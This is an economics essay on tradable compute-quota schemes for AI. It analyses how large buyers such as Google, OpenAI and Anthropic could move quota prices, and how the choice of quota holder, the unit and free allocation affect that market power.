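# Market power and private demand information in tradable compute-quota schemes

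## How a compute quota would be traded, and what large buyers could do to the price

Under a tradable compute-quota scheme, a public authority limits the total computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) firms may use or install in a given period, divides that total into units, and lets the firms trade the units among themselves. Computing power, or "compute", is the work that specialised chips do to train a model or run it for users. Some advocates of such schemes want to slow the development of dangerous systems, while others want to save electricity or pay the public a share of the proceeds.

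The model for a tradable compute quota is the cap-and-trade system for pollution. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Christoph writes in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators initially issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the limit, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%, though other climate policies contributed. Thousands of power plants and factories take part in the carbon market. A compute market would be much narrower, since a few cloud companies and AI developers would account for most of the demand. A firm that buys a large share of the quota would have some influence over its price.

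### Quotas, marginal values and the case for trade

A compute quota is a tradable right to use or install a stated amount of computing power in a stated period. The cap is the total number of quotas the regulator issues for that period. How much a firm will pay for a quota depends on its marginal value, which is what one more unit is worth to the firm. Marginal value normally falls as a firm acquires more quotas, because it puts the first ones to the most profitable uses. The clearing price is the price at which total demand for quotas equals the number on offer.

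Suppose, for example, that the cap is 10 units. One side of the market is a single large buyer, and the other is a group of small buyers, each too small to affect the price. Each side's marginal value is 10 − q (in millions of dollars per unit, say), where q is the number of units that side holds. An extra unit is thus worth 10 to a side with none, 5 to a side with five, and nothing to a side with ten.

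At a price p, each side wants 10 − p units, the quantity at which its marginal value falls to p. Together they want 20 − 2p units, which equals the cap of 10 when p is 5. The clearing price is therefore 5, and each side holds 5 units. The total value of q units to one side is the area under its marginal-value line, 10q − q²/2. This is 37.5 for 5 units, so the total for both sides is 75.

An equal split of the ten units gives the highest total value. If the large buyer holds q units and the small buyers hold the rest, the total is 75 − (q − 5)², which is 75 when each side holds five, 66 when the large buyer holds eight, and 50 when one side holds everything. With eight units, the large buyer values its last unit at 2, while the small buyers, with two, would value another at 8. Moving units from the large buyer to the small buyers therefore raises the total until the two marginal values are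 equal.

A regulator who knew both demand lines could assign five quotas to each side. Trade is useful because the regulator does not know them. Suppose it gives the large buyer eight quotas and the small buyers two. If everyone treats the price of 5 as given, the large buyer sells the three quotas that are worth less than 5 to it, and the small buyers purchase three that are worth more than 5 to them. The large buyer ends with compute worth 37.5 and 15 in cash. This total of 52.5 is 4.5 more than the 48 its eight quotas were worth to it. The small buyers pay 15 and also gain 4.5. If the regulator had instead given all ten quotas to the small buyers, the large buyer would have bought five for 25. Both allocations lead to the same final use of compute but different payments.

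The economist W. David Montgomery proved the general version of this result in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972). He showed that trade in a competitive market for pollution licences meets the environmental target at the lowest cost, whatever the initial distribution of the licences. His model was more complicated than the example above because it had many locations, and a tonne of pollution does more harm in some places than in others. The argument is simpler for a compute quota that counts the same wherever its holder uses it. Every firm buys or sells until its own marginal value equals the price. Since all firms face the same price, their marginal values end up equal, and no further exchange can raise the total value.

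This result is attractive to politicians because it lets the regulator decide who gets the quotas on grounds of fairness, or by bargaining, without wasting compute. But the proof assumes that every participant takes the price as given, which a buyer with half of the market is unlikely to do.

### A buyer large enough to move the price

Suppose the regulator sells all ten quotas at the clearing price. At any price p, the small buyers take 10 − p quotas, which leaves p for the large buyer. Economists call the amount left at each price the large buyer's residual supply. In this example, the price equals the number of quotas the large buyer takes. If it asks for 5, every buyer pays 5 per quota. If it asks for 4, the price has to fall to 4 before the small buyers want the other 6.

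| | Large buyer takes 5 | Large buyer takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing price | 5 | 4 |
| Large buyer's gain after payment | 12.5 | 16 |
| Small buyers' gain after payment | 12.5 | 18 |
| Regulator's revenue | 50 | 40 |
| Total value | 75 | 74 |

By asking for four units instead of five, the large buyer gives up compute worth 5.5 but cuts its bill by 9, from 25 to 16, for a net gain of 3.5. The saving is more than the fifth unit's price of 5 because buying that unit also raised the price of each of the other four by 1.

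This is monopsony power, a buyer's ability to lower the price by buying less. It matters here because the firms that most need compute are also the ones whose purchases set the price, and the units they decline go to users who value them less. The loss in total value is small in this case, 1 out of 75, but the transfer of money is much larger. The regulator loses 10 in revenue, and the small buyers also gain because they pay the lower price too. If the small buyers had owned the quotas at the start, they would have been the sellers and would have borne the loss themselves.

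Conversely, a seller has monopoly power when it can raise the price by selling less. The large buyer that receives eight free quotas would, as a price-taker, sell three of them for a total of 15. If it sells only two, the small buyers pay 6 for each, so it collects 12 and keeps the third, which is worth 4.5 to it, for a total of 16.5. Monopoly power matters in a compute scheme because free quotas can make the largest firms suppliers to their smaller competitors.

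The remaining difficulty is private demand information, meaning what a firm knows about its own marginal value that the regulator and its rivals do not. Without it, the regulator cannot tell a firm that is holding back from a firm that has little use for compute. Suppose the regulator sees the large buyer take 4 units at a price of 4. The buyer could be a firm with a marginal value of 10 − q that is deliberately buying too little, or a price-taker with a marginal value of 8 − q, for which 4 units is the efficient amount. The two cases call for opposite responses, but the regulator sees the same price and purchase in both.

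### Three proposals of 2026

No government appears to have adopted a tradable compute quota as of October 2026. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites as precedents the European Union's AI Act and the American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both used counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the elementary calculations that chips perform) as thresholds for oversight, and neither created anything that a firm could sell. Google has run a market for computing quota, but only among its own teams.

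Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient, partly to cut emissions and partly so that academics and small companies can keep up with the leaders. Their cap applies to inference, which means running a finished model for its users. They exclude training because they think a limit there would damage research. Every company above a certain number of FLOPs would receive annual allowances in units of power, for example ten allowances of one megawatt each. They estimate that answering OpenAI's prompts took about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day in 2025, an average draw of about 35 megawatts. OpenAI would therefore have needed about 35 of these one-megawatt allowances, and it would surely need more now.

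The regulator would hand out the allowances free, since Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without a scheme. They take the formula from existing carbon markets:

A = O × B × C

Here A is the company's allowance and O its output, which they equate with the number of FLOPs it already performs. B is a benchmark for the power that one FLOP should need, and C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator can raise or lower for each company. A company that needs only half the benchmark power could double its computing on the same allowance, or keep its computing where it was and sell half of the allowance. It could also bank what it does not use, that is, keep it for a later year. (An allowance that grows with a company's own output sits awkwardly with the idea of a fixed cap.)

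To show that the scheme reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi give each company a simple objective. A company that performs x FLOPs suffers a performance loss of x^(−k), which shrinks as x grows, and pays a running cost of a per FLOP. Without a scheme it chooses

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme it can also buy or sell FLOPs at a price b, and its choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

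Since b is positive, the second number is smaller. The company's allowance does not appear in the formula and determines only how much the company buys or sells. This is a simple case of Montgomery's independence result.

This whole argument depends on the allowance price, b, which Bornstein and Bedi do not derive. They assume that each company trades at a set price, and they do not require purchases to equal sales. Let k be 1 and let a and b both be 0.01, in arbitrary units. A company then performs 10 units of computing without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. Suppose that all companies are identical and each has allowances for 10 units. Each wants to sell about 2.9 units and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and computing returns to 10. If each has allowances for only 5 units, the price must rise to 0.03. The reduction in computing therefore comes from the scarcity of allowances,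 which also determines the price.

If the price depends on companies' trades, a single large company can move it. In the paper's notation, y is the amount a company sells, and is negative for purchases. A price-taker weighs each extra FLOP against the price b. A large company would weigh it against b + y·b′(y), where b′(y), the change in price when it sells a little more, is negative. As a seller, it earns less than b on its last unit, so it sells less than a price-taker would. As a buyer, it pays more than b for its last unit, so it buys less. These are the two kinds of market power from the example, and the set price removes both.

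That omission is strange, because Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, led by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They come closest to the problem when they remark that a regulator could use a low assistance factor to punish "monopolistic actions", but they do not say what would count as one. A regulator would have to recognise such an action before punishing it, and in the example above even a complete record of trades was not enough for that.

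In an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph instead proposes capping the compute that developers may use for high-stakes training runs in a given period. The regulator would decide which runs qualify based on the amount of compute and other signs of capability. Developers would need permits in units of compute, adjusted by a multiplier based on independent evaluators' assessment of the risk of each developer's work. A developer with weak safeguards might need 1.5 permits for each unit of compute, and a careful one 0.8. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules. Christoph expects permit auctions to raise revenue, so developers would pay for their quotas instead of receiving them free. He would spend the revenue on audit capacity and safety infrastructure in countries that lack them.

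When multipliers differ, trade does not equalise the value of an extra unit of compute across developers. At a permit price of 5, a developer with a multiplier of 1 expands its training until another unit of compute is worth 5 to it, while a developer with a multiplier of 1.5 stops when another unit is worth 7.5. This gap is intentional, because the multiplier is meant to make risky computing more expensive. The multiplier also means that the number of permits does not by itself determine the total amount of compute. Ten permits cover 10 units if every multiplier is 1, and 12.5 units if every multiplier falls to 0.8. Christoph does not say whether the regulator would then issue fewer permits.

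Christoph complains that frontier development is concentrating in a handful of firms, but he does not discuss the possibility that those firms would set the price in his auctions. He does acknowledge other weaknesses in his scheme: the definition of a high-stakes run, developers who split their work into pieces below the threshold, and the danger that monitoring becomes government surveillance. He expects trading to send scarce compute to its most valuable uses. Montgomery reached the same conclusion, but only on the condition that firms take the price as given. Christoph also does not specify an auction format, which matters a great deal when there are few bidders.

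The third design is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the scenario's authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

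Plan A's permits cover the production of hardware, whereas Bornstein and Bedi and Christoph would ration its use. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the central passage. The participating countries limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer would have expected a higher price given the plan's assumptions. Rodriguez and Cox give a different limit of one doubling a year through compute cap-and-trade, but this seems to refer to economic growth rather than the output of chip and robot factories.

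In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau describes governments that auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox also use the proceeds to fund a dividend. Before any auction, countries would have to divide the total among themselves, which the reviewer on LessWrong thinks would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit that starts from the number each country already has.

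Policing the supply of AI chips looks easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order that the chips be delivered only to licensed customers. However, permits might also cover ordinary consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* includes cap-and-trade as one option if production of consumer chips heads for about twice its current level. That would bring in makers of computers and games consoles, whose demand for quotas has little to do with AI.

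In the interview, Kokotajlo calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI terrible, and under Plan A companies publish their research so that dozens of others can catch up with the leaders. If that worked, demand for permits would be spread more widely than demand for compute is today, and large buyers would be less of a problem. But catching up takes years, and an early auction would be held before the other companies had done so. The passage on permits includes a cap and a price, but no limit on the share that one company may buy.

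If all 80 million American robots needed a permit at $200,000 each, the permits would cost $16 trillion. A buyer or group of buyers that pushed the price down by 1% would take $160 billion from the dividend. Economists have begun to study such permits as a way to share the gains from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued permits for compute and robots in its survey of policies for doing so. Its model leaves monopoly power unspecified so that the paper can compare many policies within one framework.

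## Choosing the unit and the quota holder, and measuring concentration

A buyer's influence on the price depends partly on its share of the market. The regulator shapes that share before trading begins by deciding which company must hold the quota for a given chip, and whether a quota covers any chip at any time or only certain chips, places and hours.

### Who must hold the quota

The regulator could require quotas from the company that owns the chips, the cloud company that operates them, or the AI developer whose models run on them. These are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, whereas Google owns chips, rents many of them to customers, including Anthropic, and keeps the rest for its own products and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

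The research organisation Epoch AI estimates both the ownership and the use of AI chips. It counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

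Use is more evenly spread than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The approximate shares in the table are of the 20 million sold for owners and of the 16 million running for developers. The last column is for a scheme that applies only to the five developers listed, as might happen if the cap covered only the most advanced models.

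| | Owners hold quotas | Developers hold quotas | Only these five developers need quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind as developer) | 25% | 10% | 26% |
| Meta (its AI laboratory as developer) | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| OpenAI | close to 0 | 11% | 28% |
| Anthropic | close to 0 | 7% | 19% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 3% | 4% | 10% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 35%, which is most of what is missing from the first column. In the second column, other users account for more than 60% of running compute, including the search and advertising systems of Google and Meta. If Google had to hold quotas for those systems as well as for DeepMind, its share would be at least 12%, and it would be a larger buyer than OpenAI.

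These shares are rough. The 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and if installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running in total. The extremes of both ranges put OpenAI's share anywhere between 8% and 18%. The shares are also old. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending was growing only threefold a year.

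A rule that requires the cloud operator to hold quota would give shares close to the owners' shares, but it would need to define "operator". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, and how Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. Outside investors own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centres. A single chip could involve an investor who paid for it, a small cloud company that runs it, Microsoft, which rents it and rents it out again, and OpenAI, which uses it.

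Ownership changes slowly and is fairly easy to check, since so few companies make the chips. Use can change as soon as a contract is signed. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Applied to the figures for the end of 2025, that one contract would raise Anthropic's share from 7% to 9% and halve SpaceXAI's. If owners held the quotas, neither company's share would change.

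A developer rule also has to settle whose compute it is when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says this choice can shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%. Anthropic pays for such compute and books all the revenue, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for it and booked a fifth of the revenue. A regulator that followed the companies' accounts would therefore attribute the same activity to the developer in Anthropic's case and to the cloud company in OpenAI's.

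The difficulty is greater if the cap applies to only one kind of computing, as in Bornstein and Bedi's proposal for inference and Christoph's for high-stakes training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers. Under an inference-only cap, the regulator would need to monitor that split closely, because a company short of quotas would gain by reporting some of its inference as research.

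Even so, the developer rule looks like the better starting point for a broad scheme. It roughly halves the largest buyer's share and gives the quota to the company that knows what the compute is worth. Cloud companies meter their customers for billing, so they could report the same readings to the regulator. The reduction in concentration disappears in a narrow scheme, because with only five developers in the market, OpenAI's share would be higher than Google's is among owners.

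### Contracts and shareholdings between clouds and developers

All of these shares treat each company as a separate bidder, an assumption that Anthropic's finances show can be doubtful. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) lists Anthropic's minimum commitments to its suppliers: $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference.

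Such contracts change what a developer will pay for a quota. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $4 to a developer and rents for $2.50. A developer that can still decline to rent will pay up to $1.50 for the quota it needs to use that hour. One that owes the rent whether or not it uses the chip will pay up to $4. It wants the same number of quotas at any price below $4, so its demand hardly responds to the price. If the cap leaves it short of quotas, it pays rent on idle chips. Under an owner rule, the cloud company would need the quota before it could deliver, and a shortage could lead to a dispute over who had broken the contract.

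The suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg calculations cited by Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit adds that the stake is capped at 12% and carries no votes or board seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the holders of the company's non-voting stock as primarily "strategic business partners". A regulator that combined only companies under common control would count Amazon and Anthropic separately.

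It would be right about the votes, but the two still share many interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models and keep a fee, and those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The three companies also sell their own models, and Anthropic warns investors that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A developer's cloud supplier therefore knows more about its demand than the regulator does, and could use that knowledge if it also bids for quotas.

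Ownership may soon be less clear. Tom's Hardware mentions five-year equipment leases for some of the Google-designed chips that Anthropic uses, and regulators applying an owner rule would have to decide whether a company with such a lease counts as an owner. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. It would then need quotas under an owner rule too.

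### How finely to divide the unit

Even a single, undivided quota needs a unit of measurement, and the choice affects companies' relative size. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% of OpenAI's capacity if one measures electric power (1.4 against 1.9 gigawatts), 68% in H100-equivalents, and only 42% if one goes by what the two spent on cloud compute during the year. (The 1.4 gigawatts come from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, so they deserve some suspicion.)

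Peak speed is also a poor guide to what a chip can do in practice. Another index, from Epoch AI, estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, so it accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity on that index but only 50% of total peak speed, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A quota based on peak speed would therefore favor companies with Blackwell chips, which get more inference out of each unit of quota. However, in a test with one real model, a recent Blackwell chip reached about half the throughput that the index predicted.

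One response is to issue separate quotas for each type of chip. There may also be reasons to separate quotas by place and time, particularly if the aim is to save electricity, because a data centre strains its local grid most when demand peaks. But four chip types, ten regions and twelve months would make 480 markets, each with fewer bidders than a single combined market.

If quotas were split by chip type or location, some might have only one bidder that mattered. Anthropic used about 7% of all running AI compute at the end of 2025. But if Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity, which Epoch AI considers plausible, Anthropic used about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. Splitting quotas by location could concentrate demand even more. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was its only or main user, so most of the demand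 for a separate Indiana quota would come from one company.

Multipliers like those Christoph proposes for risk could avoid some of this. An hour on a more capable chip, or in a region with a weak grid, might require 1.5 quotas instead of one, and every firm would still bid in the same market. But the regulator would have to set the multipliers, whereas separate markets would produce a price for each type and place. That price may not be a useful guide if a small market has a large buyer.

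### Google's internal quota market

Google has had to make this choice in practice. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand chips to its own teams for training models. Google used to divide such chips among business units every three or six months. The marketplace now sets a price for each type of chip and clears about once a minute.

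Teams pay in credits that their business unit issues. Google gives each unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power so that it cannot become richer by issuing more credits. If a unit with a weight of 100 issues 50 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 in a common currency. If it issues 200, each is worth 0.5. The units pay Google real dollars for their weights, and could have spent that money on staff or other equipment.

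A program bids for each team, using the team's list of jobs, its credits and any price limit it has set. The bid is an amount of credits, and the team receives as many chips as the bid will buy, up to the number it needs. Suppose two teams bid 60 and 40 credits for ten chips. The price is 10 credits per chip, and they get six and four. If the team that bid 60 can use only five chips, the price falls to 8 and each team gets five.

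Sivan and colleagues compare the marketplace with a conventional pool of similar size and the same type of chip. On average, 93% of the chips in the marketplace were busy, against 75% in the conventional pool. Low-priority jobs, which run on chips that would otherwise be idle, occupied less than 6% of the marketplace and 33.5% of the conventional pool. The gap is therefore larger for work that the company had given priority, which occupied about 87% of the marketplace and 42% of the conventional pool. The two pools may have differed in other ways, since Google did not assign teams to them at random. Also, a busy chip is not necessarily doing the most valuable work.

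Google considered running a separate market in each location, which it calls a "cell", but chose one global market for each type of chip because it found supply within cells too fragmented. Cell markets would have been thin, with volatile prices and unstable schedules, and smaller cells were already about 3% less busy than larger ones. Under the global market, a quota guarantees a chip somewhere in the world, which may not be where a job has to run. Google accepted this drawback in return for stable prices. In about 10% of cases, teams had enough quota but still faced competition for chips in a particular cell.

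Google's marketplace has thousands of daily users, but its designers judged that it could not support separate markets by location. A regulator would face the same choice about whether to split the market, with fewer bidders.

Two rules limit abuse. The first allows a team to bid only at a rate it could sustain for 120 minutes. A team with 1,200 credits and no new income could therefore spend at most 10 a minute, which stops it from putting all its savings into a brief spike. The second caps bids in proportion to each team's income, so that teams cannot hoard credits and then flood the market. These rules stabilise prices, but neither would prevent a well-funded team from moving prices for as long as its credits lasted.

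Sivan and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which Google's system can still be manipulated. Google charges teams only for the chips they use, so a team could raise the price for everyone else, without paying, by submitting a huge job that is very unlikely to start. A business unit could also manipulate the value of its own currency. Suppose a unit with a weight of 100 issues 200 credits an hour, and one of its teams saves 1,000 credits, worth 500 in the common currency. If the unit then cut its issue to 50 an hour, the savings would be worth 2,000. A public scheme that used money would avoid the currency problem, but it would still have the first problem if firms could bid for quotas without paying for what they won.

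*Quota Marketplace* proves that its market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one team better off without making another worse off. If such an allocation existed, the team that gained must have been unable to afford its share of it, or it would have bought it. No other team could have bought its own share for less than it actually spent. The better allocation would therefore cost more in total than the actual one. But both consist of the same chips at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and the better allocation cannot exist.

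The proof requires each team to treat prices as fixed when it considers what else it might have bought. Sivan and colleagues assume that no single team can significantly affect prices, so the proof does not cover a buyer with a quarter of the market. They also assume that teams can predict their future needs and prices.

The occupancy figures do not fill that gap, because Google's teams have little reason to behave like rival companies. A team that spends fewer credits can buy more compute later, but it cannot pay the savings out to shareholders, and it does not profit when another Google team runs short. Company policy forbids teams from deliberately disrupting each other. When two units disagree about whose work matters more, their superiors can settle it by changing the weights, which no regulator could do with OpenAI and Anthropic. The marketplace is good evidence that frequent trading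 in compute quotas is technically possible, but weak evidence about what a few competitors would do with real money at stake.

### How far one buyer can move the price

Suppose the regulator offers Q quotas at a single price p, and one buyer, who received no free quotas, buys a share s of them. The other buyers take the price as given, and their demand has elasticity η, so they cut their purchases by η% when the price rises by 1%.

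To obtain one more quota, the large buyer must get the others to give one up. They hold (1 − s)Q quotas, so one quota is a fraction 1/((1 − s)Q) of their holdings. The price must therefore rise by a fraction 1/(η(1 − s)Q). The large buyer pays this increase on all of its sQ quotas, which costs it p × s/(η(1 − s)) on top of the price of the extra quota. It keeps buying until its marginal value equals the full cost, so that

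(marginal value − price)/price = s/(η(1 − s)).

The right-hand side measures the buyer's influence on the price. If η is 0.5, a buyer with a 10% share has an influence of 0.22, so it stops buying when another quota is still worth 22% more to it than the price. A buyer with a 40% share has an influence of 1.33. At a price of 5, that buyer would not buy another quota worth less than 11.67 to it.

In the running example, the large buyer did better by asking for 4 units instead of 5. By the formula, its best choice is 3⅓ units at a price of 3.33. Another unit is then worth 6.67 to it, twice the price, so its influence is 1. The formula also gives 1, because the large buyer's share is one third, the small buyers' elasticity at that price is 0.5, and ⅓ ÷ (0.5 × ⅔) = 1. Compared with taking 5 units, the large buyer's gain rises from 12.5 to 16.7, while the total value falls from 75 to 72.2 and the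 regulator's revenue falls from 50 to 33.3.

This example also shows that market share can be a misleading measure of market power. If the large buyer took the price as given, it would hold half of the quotas. When it buys less to exploit its power, its share falls to a third. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The small buyers add almost nothing to it, so it falls from 2,500 to about 1,100. A regulator that relied on the index would think the market had become more competitive.

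A buyer's influence over the price also depends on η. A buyer with 10% of the market has an influence of 0.44 if η is 0.25, while a buyer with 25% has an influence of 0.33 if η is 1. The smaller buyer has more influence because the other buyers are less willing to change how much they buy. Anthropic's contracts suggest that this could happen with compute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts Reuters' finding that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Developers with such commitments would give up few quotas when the price rose, so η would be low for everyone who bid against them.

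With η at 0.5 throughout, the choices of holder and unit lead to very different results:

| Who needs the quotas | Largest buyer | Share | Price influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI chips | Google | 25% | about 0.7 |
| All users of AI chips, with each laboratory separate | OpenAI | 11% | about 0.25 |
| The five leading developers | OpenAI | 28% | about 0.8 |
| Users of Trainium2 chips | Anthropic | 58% | about 2.8 |

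In reality η should be higher in the rows for a single type of chip, because users can switch to another type when the quota becomes expensive. But it would have to be above 5 to bring Anthropic's influence in the Trainium2 market down to OpenAI's in the market for all chips.

The formula also shows how shareholdings affect influence. A company that owns 9% of a developer bears 9% of the developer's extra cost when the price rises. If each buys 10% of the quotas, the company acts as though s in the numerator were 10.9%, which raises its influence only from 0.22 to 0.24. If the two firms bid as one, their share would be 20% and their influence 0.5. A regulator should therefore worry less about a small non-voting stake than about any arrangement that could let a cloud company and a developer coordinate their bids.

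These figures will soon be out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's compute between them, grow a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80% within five years. If they split it equally, each company's share would rise from 10% to 40%, and with η at 0.5 its influence would rise from 0.22 to 1.33. A cap on compute would slow this growth, but it would not necessarily stop the two from taking a larger share of the compute allowed under the cap.

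The formula would also have to change if a company starts with free quotas, because its influence then depends on how many it goes on to buy or sell. The same is true if the other buyers are large too, because they will also hold back their purchases, and η will no longer describe how they respond.

Even in the simple case, the regulator does not know η, because it depends on how quickly the other buyers' marginal values fall, which is private information. Buyers guard this information carefully. Anthropic, for example, redacted the total of its compute commitments from the public version of its filing. The regulator cannot simply ask the buyers, because every large buyer wants the regulator to believe that the others' demand is elastic, which makes the buyer's own influence look small.

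Records of past trades would be of limited use for estimating how buyers respond to a higher price alone, because prices and purchases can rise together when demand for AI grows. To isolate that response, the regulator would need to see what happens when supply changes for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a cap reduction it had announced years before. It would have no such record at the first sale, but it could still work with a range for η. If it believed that η was between 0.25 and 1, a buyer with a 10% share would have an influence of between 0.11 and 0.44.

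The elasticity also depends on when the sale takes place. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer that needs quotas next month for chips it has already paid for will buy them at almost any price. If the quotas begin in two years, the developer can still sign a smaller contract with its cloud supplier, so η should be higher and a large buyer's influence lower.

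## Giving quotas away free

The estimates of price influence so far assume that a firm starts with no quotas and has to buy all it needs. Carbon markets often give allowances away instead, and Bornstein and Bedi list the European Union, China, California and South Korea as examples. Selling permits works like a tax, and Growiec and colleagues treat the permit sales in Plan A as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. Free quotas leave that money with the firms. They also affect market power, since a firm that already holds the quotas it needs has nothing to gain from moving the price.

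### Hahn's model of a large firm with free quotas

Hahn developed the standard model of this effect in his doctoral thesis, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), and published it in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). He was studying a possible permit market for sulphur pollution in Los Angeles. In the model, one firm can move the price and all the others take it as given. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes the model in two stages. The large firm first announces how much it will buy or sell, and the small firms then trade until the market clears.

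Suppose the large firm receives g free quotas and ends up holding q. It buys q − g quotas, or sells some if this number is negative. The small firms hold the rest of the cap, and the price p(q) is whatever makes them content with that amount. The more the large firm holds, the less remains for the others, so p(q) rises with q. If V(q) is the value of q units of compute to the large firm, its gain is

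V(q) − p(q) × (q − g).

Holding one more quota adds the marginal value v(q). It costs the price of that quota, and it also raises the price of every other quota the firm buys. The firm's best choice is therefore where

v(q) = p(q) + p′(q) × (q − g),

where p′(q) is the rise in price when the firm holds one more unit. For a buyer, the right-hand side is the marginal outlay, the full addition to its bill. For a seller, q − g is negative and the right-hand side is the marginal revenue, which is less than the price because each extra sale lowers the price of all the others. Only when q equals g does the second term disappear and the large firm's marginal value equal the price, as it does for everyone else.

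In the running example, the large buyer's marginal value is 10 − q and the price equals q. The condition becomes 10 − q = q + (q − g), so the large buyer holds

q = (10 + g)/3.

| Free quotas to the large buyer | Its trade | Its final holding | Price | Its marginal value | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buys 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 2.78 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | sells 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
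| 10 | sells 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 2.78 |

If the large buyer receives no free quotas, it buys only 3.33 units, as before. If it receives all ten, it sells only 3.33 of them. Selling one more would bring in 6.67 but reduce its income from the units it already sells by 3.33. The net gain of 3.33 equals what the unit is worth to it if kept. In both cases, 2.78 of the possible 75 in total value is lost. If it receives exactly five free quotas, it does not trade and no value is lost.

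The division of money is far less symmetrical. The large buyer gains 16.7 if it starts with none of the quotas and 66.7 if it starts with all of them.

Hahn concluded that a firm's distortion of the market depends on how much it buys or sells, not on its size alone. According to Montero, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999 in the American sulphur market, but that share alone does not show whether they had much reason to move the price. The numerator in the formula for price influence should therefore be the firm's net purchases as a share of the cap instead of its total holding.

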